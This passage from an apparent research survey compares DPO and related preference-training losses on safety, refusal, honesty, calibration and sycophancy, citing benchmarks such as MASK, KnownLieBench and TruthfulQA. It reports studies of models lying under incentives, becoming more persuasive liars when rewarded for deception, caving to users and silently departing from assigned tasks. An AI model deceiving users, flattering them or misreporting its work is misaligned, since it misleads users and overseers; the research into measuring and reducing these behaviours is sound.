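An LLM judge that favours complete answers could make under-refusal worse. Asked for help with a burglary, one model might write a detailed plan and another might decline in one sentence. The plan is more relevant to the request and contains more information, and AlpacaEval 2's instructions don't mention harm, so its judge could prefer the plan. Length control would offset only the part of that preference that comes from length.

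The judge's safety training could have the opposite effect. On Arena-Hard, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the two models' answers. If the judge refuses, it may well prefer the model that also refused.

Cao and colleagues provide some evidence about how LLM judges treat refusals. They used three kinds of attack to disguise requests about self-harm, producing 153 test prompts. Two LLM judges preferred their models' supportive replies to flat refusals in 88% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the model. Many people would also choose a supportive reply for someone in distress. Because the supportive replies were safe and better than refusals, the result doesn't show that judges prefer harmful answers.

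*STAIR* provides less direct evidence. Training Llama with ordinary DPO on an equal mix of safety and helpfulness data improved its resistance to attacks but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.6% to 15.3%. *STAIR* attributes the drop to a conflict between the two aims. However, SFT on the same data lowered the win rate further, to 9.2%, so the judge may have penalized the style of the training answers rather than the extra caution.

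A judge's preference for complete answers could do more damage when the judge labels the training data. If the judge rates a harmful answer above a refusal, DPO will train the model to refuse less often. This might have contributed to the drop in refusals after training on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, but it can't explain the drop after arithmetic training, which used no preference labels.

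Researchers could test judges directly by showing them a harmful answer and a correct refusal to the same request, then measuring how often they choose the refusal. They could run the test with the standard AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard instructions, then again with added instructions on how to treat dangerous requests. The test would also need harmless requests, because a judge that always prefers refusals would reward models for refusing those too.

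## Honesty: truthfulness, stated confidence and agreement with the user

In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues list honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness among the aims of alignment. Researchers use the word "honesty" for four different properties. The first is correctness. The second is honesty in the strict sense, which means the model doesn't assert anything its own evidence contradicts. The third is calibration, which means the confidence the model expresses matches how often it is right. The fourth is the absence of sycophancy, which is agreeing with users merely to please them.

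Suppose a user writes, "I'm a healthy adult, so I can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day, can't I?" and the model replies, "Yes, 4 grams, without any doubt." The model also gives this figure when asked neutrally, but its answers about drug doses are right only 70% of the time when stated as certain, and it would have agreed just as readily if the user had suggested 5 grams.

| Property | Result | Reason |
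|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Pass | 4 grams is the usual daily maximum for a healthy adult |
| Honesty | Pass | The model gives the same figure in reply to a neutral question |
| Calibration | Fail | The model claims certainty but is right only 70% of the time |
| Freedom from sycophancy | Fail | The model would also have agreed to 5 grams |

Someone can check whether this reply is correct by reading it alone, but testing the other three properties requires more evidence. Honesty requires asking a neutral version of the question, calibration requires many answers, and sycophancy requires a second conversation in which the user holds a different opinion.

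Sycophancy and dishonesty often occur together, but one can occur without the other. If the model agreed to 5 grams while its own estimate was still 4, it would be both sycophantic and dishonest. If the user's remark had changed the model's estimate, the model would be too easily swayed, but it wouldn't be lying.

### TruthfulQA and the spread between variants

When papers proposing DPO variants test anything close to honesty, they usually use TruthfulQA, often because it was one of the six tasks on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Its 817 questions concern subjects on which many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. In the version most papers use, the model doesn't write an answer. The test supplies several true and false answers to each question and measures the probability that the model gives to each one:

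$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{true}} P(a \mid x) + \sum_{\text{false}} P(a \mid x)}$$

The final result, known as MC2, is the average over all the questions.

MC2 can change even when a model's ranking of the answers stays the same. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and two false answers 0.02 each. The score is 50%. Now suppose training makes each probability proportional to its old value squared. The score rises to about 56% because the model has become more confident in the answer it already ranked first, although it has learned nothing about the subject.

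Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that tests like TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy. A model that knows more facts scores higher, even if it would lie when given a reason to. They note that TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more misconceptions, but then rose with size among even larger models.

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest comparison of variants on this test. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from three starting points: a model that had already been through SFT, the raw pretrained model, and an instruction-tuned version released by Mistral. The SFT scores come from models trained on UltraChat without any preference training by the researchers.

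| Method | From the SFT model (%) | From the pretrained model (%) | From the instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.7 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| DPO | 44.8 | 51.2 | 68.2 |
| IPO | 41.4 | 52.3 | 67.0 |
| KTO | 45.9 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| CPO | 45.1 | 50.0 | 63.9 |

The four preference methods' scores differ by at most 4.5 points when they share a starting point, and their order changes between columns, with IPO last in one and second in another. With 817 questions, the sampling error on a single score can reach about 3.4 points, although comparisons on the same questions are somewhat more precise. Saeidi and colleagues also used the same learning rate and the same $\beta$ for every method, so better tuning might change the order again. DPO's score varied by 23 points across starting points, much more than the scores varied between methods.

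The gain of up to 19 points over SFT in the last column is hard to interpret because Saeidi and colleagues give no score for the instruction-tuned model before further training. Preference training may have made it more truthful, or SFT on UltraChat may have made it less so. The SFT and DPO models in that column were 19 points apart on TruthfulQA but scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 7.47 and 7.51 out of 10.

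### Honesty measured apart from accuracy

Feuer and colleagues measure honesty with tests of world knowledge, which is too weak a standard. A model that knows all the answers gets full marks even if it lies whenever its operator would profit, while one that readily admits it knows little gets low marks.

Ren and colleagues' benchmark, MASK, separates the two by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement and includes a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request to draft a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. In separate conversations, the model receives three neutral prompts about the same fact. For yes-or-no facts, it also receives two indirect prompts. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's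 belief.

Writing $S$ for the statement made under pressure, $B$ for the belief and $T$ for the truth, the two measures are

$$\text{lie: } S \neq B, \qquad \text{inaccuracy: } B \neq T$$

A model lies when it says something it believes is false, even if the statement is true. If it says something false that it believes, it is wrong but not lying. The pressure prompts don't mention new evidence, since that might change what the model believes.

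Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Because these correlations have opposite signs, measuring a model's knowledge is not a good substitute for measuring its honesty.

Part of the negative correlation may come from how MASK scores answers. It can't record a model as lying if the model has no consistent belief, and smaller models more often give inconsistent answers. The headline score, one minus the lying rate, also counts evasion as honest, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Ren and colleagues report openly honest answers separately, and none of the leading models shown gave such answers in more than 46% of cases. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels on 86% of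 a sample of 150 examples, so small differences between models should be interpreted cautiously.

They also tried to make two Llama-2 models, with 7B and 13B parameters, more honest. Instructing the models to be truthful raised their honesty scores by 12 and 9 points, respectively. Training their internal activity to resemble their activity under instructions to be honest raised the scores by 7 and 13 points. They did not test DPO or any of its variants. The MASK experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did not test them either. It tested three ways of changing Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while the model writes, which raised its honesty score from 54% to between 76% and 81%.

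*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends the idea to models acting for a company. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has 112 customer-service cases. In 64 of them, a written rule entitles the customer to something, such as a refund to their card. The model first reads the rule and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The test scores its honesty only if this answer is correct. The model then receives a private business reason to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie, and talks to a simulated customer. Another language model looks for false claims and must support each finding with an exact quotation.

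The researchers then used the benchmark for training. Rewarding honest behaviour significantly reduced the rate of lying under the business incentive, while rewarding outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly increase it. Rewarding successful deception didn't make lies more frequent under the incentive either, but it made the remaining lies more successful in conversations without an incentive. A paper that reported only how often a model lies would not show that change. All of this training deliberately targeted honesty, the company's interests or successful deception, so the results don't show how ordinary preference training on UltraFeedback affects honesty.

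### Why raters may reward overconfidence

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that GPT-4 rated the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset on four aspects, including honesty, which the dataset's creators define in terms of a model knowing the limits of its knowledge and expressing uncertainty. This definition is close to calibration, and a rater who applied it well would favour candid answers. The preference data for Tülu 3, a family of open models, uses similar ratings from GPT-4o.

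A preference pair, however, records only which answer was preferred. Suppose a developer ranks answers by the average of four ratings, each out of 5. A confident answer gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for following instructions, 4 for truthfulness and 3 for honesty, an average of 4.25. A more candid answer gets 3, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4. The confident answer becomes the chosen one, and DPO trains the model to prefer it, including the overconfidence that lowered its honesty score.

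Raters' difficulty in spotting errors makes this worse. Suppose a model can state an answer flatly or hedge it, and that raters like the flat version better unless they notice that it is wrong. If the model is right with probability $a$ and raters notice a share $k$ of its errors, they prefer the flat version with probability

$$1 - (1-a)\,k$$

With $a = 0.4$ and $k = 0.5$, this is 0.7, so raters reward a model for sounding confident even though it is wrong more often than right. If raters notice fewer than half of the errors, the flat version wins most comparisons no matter how unreliable the model is. Feuer and colleagues' judge gave a small penalty for an altered fact, which suggests that low values of $k$ are realistic for LLM judges.

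Preference training can turn a moderate preference into near-certainty. The exact solution to the objective that DPO shares with RLHF raises raters' preference odds to the power $1/\beta$. If a model starts out equally likely to give an answer with or without a hedge, and 70% of raters prefer the unhedged version, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the solution makes that version about 4,800 times as likely as the hedged one. The model would almost never hedge, even though 30% of raters preferred the hedged version. Real training stops well short of this solution, and a larger $\beta$ would weaken the effect.

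*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes that DPO makes the probabilities a model gives to its answers overconfident, because DPO fits rankings, whereas SFT fits how often answers occur in the data. But those probabilities are distinct from the confidence a model expresses in words, and a model could be miscalibrated on one measure and not the other.

### Calibration after preference training

Researchers commonly measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

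$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, its ECE is 0.20 and its Brier score is 0.25. If its stated confidence were 70% each time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.21. A model can therefore have an ECE of zero without giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

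*TUR-DPO* (2026) proposes a DPO variant that gives less weight to preference pairs it rates as uncertain, and the paper does report calibration. It reports a lower expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score for this method than for SFT or ordinary DPO. When the researchers added harmless distractions to the prompts, the new method's ECE stayed within 0.01 of its original value, while DPO's rose by 0.02. They took the confidence values from verifiers and judges where these were available, so the results are weak evidence about whether the trained model sounds appropriately confident to a user.

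*Forward versus Backward* (2026) measured how many of its own errors a model flagged when it checked its answers by working backwards. The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, 44.7% after DPO on forward reasoning alone, and 46.3% after DPO on backward checking alone. The paper suggests that training on pairs in which the chosen answer is always correct may make the model more confident in general, even on questions where doubt would be appropriate.

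Another explanation is that the trained models were more accurate, so their remaining errors were probably harder to catch. Having each model check the same set of wrong answers would separate this effect from a real loss of self-criticism. The experiment used ordinary DPO, so it can't show whether IPO's limited target, for example, would preserve more self-criticism.

### Whether preference data favour agreement

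The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like to hear that they are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three datasets of human preferences. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic-HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers most often received the same grade.

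Some of this agreement is appropriate, because users are often right. Cases where the user's claim is false are more informative. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic-HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Human preferences can therefore reward sycophancy strongly in one dataset and slightly penalise it in another. The comparison did not include UltraFeedback, the usual dataset for DPO variants.

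Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment, but only with reinforcement learning. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using an LLM judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, so typical judging instructions may have a smaller effect. It is not yet known whether training with DPO would produce the same result.

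### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DPO and several variants using OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claiming that a textbook disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

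This rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to one half of the preference data, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone led to a rate of 35%, or 0.6% with the labels reversed.

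The explanation follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the model writing the chosen answers gives to a text, and $p_R$ the probability that the model writing the rejected answers gives to it. For two answers, one from each model, the chance that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

The reward that best explains the labels is therefore $\log (p_C/p_R)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the large and small models, respectively, would write a given response. DPO teaches the trained model to favour responses that the large model is more likely to write than the small one. If this preference generalises, the trained model also picks up habits that no training example shows. Across 15 models trained on data from different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers'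 sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy rate.

The data supports this explanation. Only 4% of the preference examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and none of these corrections was followed by a sycophantic answer. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A person checking the dataset for flattery would therefore have approved it. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

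When Blank and colleagues trained the same model with KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO and two versions of APO, sycophancy rose at least as much as with DPO, so the problem is not specific to DPO's loss. For IPO, they cite a different method with the same initials, so they may not have tested Azar and colleagues' loss. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which fits the idea that the model learns from the difference between the two writers.

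This source of sycophancy should be weaker when the models that write the chosen and rejected answers behave alike. In SimPO's "Instruct" condition, one model writes both answers, so the log ratio of the two rates is zero. The ranking model that picks the winner could still favour agreeable answers. For Tülu 3, whose chosen and rejected answers both came from a mixed pool of models, Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When they replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

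### Evidence that earlier stages matter more

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that models are already sycophantic before preference training. They tested three open models at each training stage. The preference stage used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and APO for SmolLM3. Of the three benchmarks they used, SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user objects. Perez measures agreement with a user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT measures whether advice protects the user's self-image, for example by avoiding direct guidance.

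| Model | SycEval, before and after (%) | Perez, before and after (%) | ELEPHANT, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the models' scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. For opinions, this percentage understates the change, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, Tülu 3's sycophancy before DPO was about 83% of its level afterwards.

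Both studies found that sycophancy under pressure rose for OLMo 3 and fell for Tülu 3, but the rise was 20 points in Blank and colleagues' test and 3 in Yang and colleagues'. Differences between the tests could explain this gap. Blank and colleagues used single short objections, to which OLMo 3 rarely gave in before DPO. Yang and colleagues had another language model write a series of increasingly forceful objections, some with citations. OLMo 3 already gave in to these 60% of the time before DPO, which left less room to detect an increase. Citations may also change a model's estimate of the truth, so giving in to them is weaker evidence of sycophancy.

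Yang and colleagues also argue from the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activates it. Average activation was broadly similar for SFT and preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. However, in all three model families, the chosen answers in the preference pairs activated the direction more than the rejected ones did, and DPO learns from that difference. Counting examples therefore probably understates the influence of preference training. In addition, other language models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data.

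*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that depart from their assigned task without saying so. In a controlled run with the safety data removed, the paper's measure of this behaviour rose by 8.7 points during SFT and by another 11.5 during DPO. The paper attributes the behaviour to post-training as a whole, but identifies DPO as the largest single contributor and as the stage after which it is hardest to detect.

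### Using DPO to make models more truthful

DPO does not necessarily make models less honest, because the same loss can be used with preference pairs that reward accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) built such pairs automatically, either by checking an answer's claims against reference texts or by using the model's own confidence in those claims. DPO on these pairs reduced factual errors in biographies and answers to medical questions.

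*Mask-DPO* (2025), which is unrelated to the MASK benchmark, refines the method by learning only from the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. Ordinary DPO would also reward a false sentence in a chosen answer that is mostly accurate. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mask-DPO reached a factuality score of 77.5%, and the paper reports that it beat two other recent methods, including one that combines SFT with ordinary DPO.

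The percentage of statements that are correct doesn't show how many statements a model produces. The trained instruction-tuned model produced about 548 correct and 161 incorrect statements. A version trained from the raw Llama model scored slightly lower, at 76.7%, but produced 631 correct and 192 incorrect statements. Some users would prefer the extra information, and others would prefer fewer errors. A model could also raise its percentage by leaving out anything difficult, so papers should report both counts.

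Preference pairs based on outside facts teach correctness, which is not the same as honesty. If the chosen answer contains a fact the model doesn't know, training may encourage the model to state things it has no basis for. Pairs based on what the model itself knows avoid this problem. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which studies models that use tools, the chosen answer states that the task is impossible when the necessary tool is missing.

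*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses DPO to train calibration directly. The model writes a set of claims and states its confidence in each. The researchers then make a corrected copy, with lower confidence in the false claims and higher confidence in the true ones, and mark it as the chosen answer. They prefer DPO to reinforcement learning for this step because separately written answers make different claims, which obscures the signal about confidence. The two answers in each of their pairs make the same claims and differ only in confidence. In an ordinary UltraFeedback pair, the answers can also differ in content, length and tone, and a single label doesn't show which difference led to the preference.

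## Whether safety depends on the loss or on the data

A researcher who proposes a new loss can defend leaving out safety tests by arguing that safety depends on the training data, since the loss has no term for it. Any reasonable loss should produce a model that refuses dangerous requests if the preference pairs favour refusal, and no loss can make up for pairs that don't. The people who assemble the SFT and preference data would then be responsible for safety.

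The sycophancy experiments by Blank and colleagues fit well with the view that safety depends on the data. Sycophancy rose with every loss they tried, and reversing the labels on the same preference pairs almost eliminated it.

### No effect or a small effect

This defence works only if the choice of loss has no effect on safety. Showing that the effect is small compared with that of the data isn't enough. Suppose changing the dataset moves a model's rate of harmful answers by 40 percentage points and changing the loss moves it by 10. Anyone deploying the model would still want to know about the 10 points.

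The weaker claim may also be true for some datasets and false for others. These invented figures show how often a model answers harmful requests after training with two losses on two kinds of preference pairs:

| Preference pairs | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal and a harmful answer | 3% | 5% |
| Two refusals | 40% | 10% |

Changing the loss makes a difference of 2 points with the first kind of pair and 30 points with the second. Changing the data makes a difference of 37 points with loss A but only 5 with loss B. Because of this statistical interaction, there is no general answer to whether the loss or the data matters more. Likelihood displacement is one reason to expect such interactions, since it depends on both the loss and how similarly the model represents the two answers in a pair.

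### How much happens before preference training

An early study measured safety after each stage of training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the original Llama-7B. They gave each model SFT on the chosen replies from about 100,000 Anthropic-HH pairs, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. The changes below are averages over the four models and both methods:

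| Property | What the test measured | Overall change | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Recognition of 983 wrong actions as wrong | Improved by 31% | Both stages |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | SFT |
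| Privacy | Repeating personal details marked as private | Leakage up 12% | Preference training |

These models are now old, and the smallest could barely follow the test instructions, so the results are more useful as history than as a guide to current models.

The bias and ethics results may also have the same cause. "Yes" was always the biased answer in the bias test and always the correct one in the ethics test, where the model had to say whether an action was morally wrong. A model that had only learned to say "Yes" more often would therefore appear both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would fit this explanation. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at recognising wrongdoing.

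The study gives some support to the idea that SFT matters more than preference training, but it can't show that data matter more than the loss, because both stages used the same dataset and differed in their training objective. About 5.7% of the chosen replies in that dataset were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Li and colleagues think SFT raised toxicity slightly because the model imitated the chosen replies, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO lowered it because they learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected replies. This explanation is plausible, but the changes were small enough to be noise.

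They also estimated which training examples contributed most to each change and suggested removing the worst ones, but did not retrain the models to check whether this works. It may not, since Blank and colleagues found that removing the examples that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it.

Feuer and colleagues provide a newer comparison by stage. They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each with SFT on a different dataset, and measured the effect of adding DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs:

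| SFT data | Safety, before and after | World knowledge, before and after | Arena-Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 43.9 → 48.9 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 47.9 → 48.5 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Starting from Magpie, DPO raised safety by 5.0 points and Arena-Hard by 22.8, while world knowledge fell by 1.8. Starting from Tülu 2, it almost tripled the Arena-Hard score and barely changed safety. The loss and the preference pairs were the same in both cases, so DPO's effect on safety depended on the starting model. Lu and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining data when they measured refusals.

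The first version of the paper concluded that SFT affects alignment the most. The safety scores support this for Tülu 2 and UltraChat, but Magpie's gain from DPO was nearly as large as the 6.7-point difference between the best and worst SFT models. After DPO, that difference shrank to 2.5 points.

However, a stable safety score is weak evidence that a model still refuses the right requests. The score combines 12 tests with about 129,000 questions in total. Its reported margin of error, about 0.3 points, is what pooling all of those questions would give, which suggests that the score weights every question equally. If so, BBQ, a test of social bias, makes up 45% of the score and XSTest only 0.3%, and a 50-point fall on XSTest would lower the score by less than 0.2 points.

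The amount of SFT data may matter more for safety than for win rates. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat before preference training. With 5–10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate they achieved with all of it. In the experiments by Feuer and colleagues, safety scores tended to rise with the size of the SFT dataset, so a developer who cut the data based on the win rate could lose some safety without noticing.

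### Different losses on the same pairs

To isolate the loss, researchers have to keep the starting model and the pairs the same. Feuer and colleagues did this with their UltraChat model and several preference methods:

| Method | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| DPO | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 48.5 | 15.7 |

ORPO had the best scores for world knowledge and instruction following, but its safety score was 4.8 points below the starting model's. The other three methods were within 1.7 points of one another.

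Even that small range is doubtful, because the paper gives two safety scores for the same UltraChat model after DPO, 48.5 in one table and 46.8 in another. The 1.7-point difference is as large as the whole range without ORPO, and DPO would have made the model slightly safer by one score and slightly less safe by the other. The two tables also give different Arena-Hard scores for the starting model. These figures are too inconsistent to rank DPO, KTO and IPO on safety, but ORPO's lower score is harder to dismiss.

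The differences were much larger in a comparison that used preference pairs about safety. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an EACL student workshop, compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity. A proactive model explains the danger or offers a safe alternative when it refuses a harmful request.

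They started from a version of LLaMA-7B with SFT on ordinary instructions only. Each method then trained it on the same mixture of 9,686 ordinary examples from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, and 10,796 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe. For safety, they tested the models on 2,465 new prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on two unfamiliar sets, with 700 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. They repeated part of the experiment with a Qwen2 model. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully:

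| Method | LLaMA, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | – | – | – |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |

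The Qwen2 experiment did not include PPO, and the paper's figures for Qwen2 with SFT only contain what looks like a misprint.

With LLaMA, the rates for DPO, KTO and ORPO differed by at most 7 points on new prompts from the training collection, but by as much as 43 points on DataAdvisor. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the loss makes little difference on unfamiliar ones.

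Whether DPO or KTO was safer also depended on the model. With LLaMA on DataAdvisor, DPO was 32 points safer than KTO, but with Qwen2, KTO was 26 points safer. ORPO was the least safe of the three in every column, which agrees with Feuer and colleagues' result.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term explains its weak results on unfamiliar prompts. Razin, Malladi and colleagues, however, protected refusals by adding an SFT term to DPO. Their models already refused most harmful requests, and the SFT term helped to preserve that behaviour. Janiak and colleagues' LLaMA model answered 91% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests before preference training, so it had few refusals to preserve. For such a model, a loss that lowers the probability of harmful answers more strongly may work better.

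Most of the other dimensions varied less. On 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the four methods' factuality scores ranged from 59% to 67% and their diversity scores from 50% to 56%. The factuality scores would therefore have been a poor guide to how the models handled dangerous requests. On the BeaverTails prompts, proactivity ranged from 23% for ORPO to 63% for DPO. Conciseness also varied widely, from 26% for DPO to 56% for PPO, although two of the paper's tables give different conciseness figures for PPO.

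Llama-3.1-70B produced most of these scores by comparing each answer with a reference answer, with ties counted as successes. When checked against 1,920 human labels, it agreed with people about harmful answers 98.4% of the time, about factuality 77.6% of the time and about conciseness 63.2% of the time. The labelled answers came from four other, stronger models, so this check doesn't directly cover the trained models. However, when GPT-4o-mini judged some of the trained models' answers, it agreed with Llama about safety at least 97% of the time. Judging errors are unlikely to explain differences of 30 or 40 points.

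The differences in safety might reflect how often the models refuse prompts in general, and the paper doesn't fully rule this out. The preference-trained models refused at most about 5% of ordinary prompts. But most of those prompts were everyday instructions rather than harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

A more serious weakness is that Janiak and colleagues describe tuning only PPO's penalty for drifting, which they adjusted after seeing false refusals rise when the model drifted too far. DPO had a $\beta$ of 0.1 and KTO a $\beta$ of 0.5, and ORPO's learning rate was eight times that of DPO and KTO. Some of the apparent differences between losses may therefore come from differences in settings.

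### What equal tuning shows

Gorbatovski and colleagues addressed the tuning problem for win rates. They compared DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four less common losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss in each scenario. They also gave ORPO a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$, which it normally lacks, so that every loss had the same starting point and the same kinds of settings. After tuning, all the other losses performed about as well as DPO or worse.

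What mattered most was whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO's preference term, depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. A pointwise loss scores each answer separately. ASFT, a pointwise relative of ORPO, makes the contrast clear. If $o(y)$ is the logarithm of an answer's odds, the two preference losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pairwise}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, o(y_w) - \beta\, o(y_l)\big)$$

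$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pointwise}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, o(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, o(y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer is a refusal with $o(y_w) = -2$, the rejected answer is harmful with $o(y_l) = -5$, and $\beta = 1$. The refusal is still fairly unlikely, but its log-odds are already 3 higher than the harmful answer's. The pairwise loss pushes the refusal's log-odds up with a strength of $\sigma(-3) = 0.05$, whereas the pointwise loss does so with a strength of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, about 19 times as hard.

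Pairwise losses generally gave better results in these experiments, which used AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, summaries of Reddit posts and mathematics. None of these tests measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The example suggests that the ranking could differ for refusals, where pushing the model directly towards the safe answer may help, as Zhao and colleagues intended with DOOR. KTO, which also scores answers separately, was safer than DPO with Qwen2 but less safe with LLaMA, so the existing results don't show which kind of loss is safer.

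Two losses that reach equal win rates after equal tuning may still differ in safety. Equal win rates do weaken the case for adopting a new loss, because a variant that no longer beats DPO after equal tuning needs some other advantage. Safety could be one, but the paper proposing the variant would have to measure it.

### What the evidence supports

The loss very likely affects safety. With the same training pairs, adding an SFT term to DPO changed whether models kept their refusals. In the CompassDPO experiments, Pythia gave far fewer unsafe answers after Dr. DPO than after DPO with the same data and settings. The large differences between DPO, KTO and ORPO also suggest an effect, although better tuning might reduce them.

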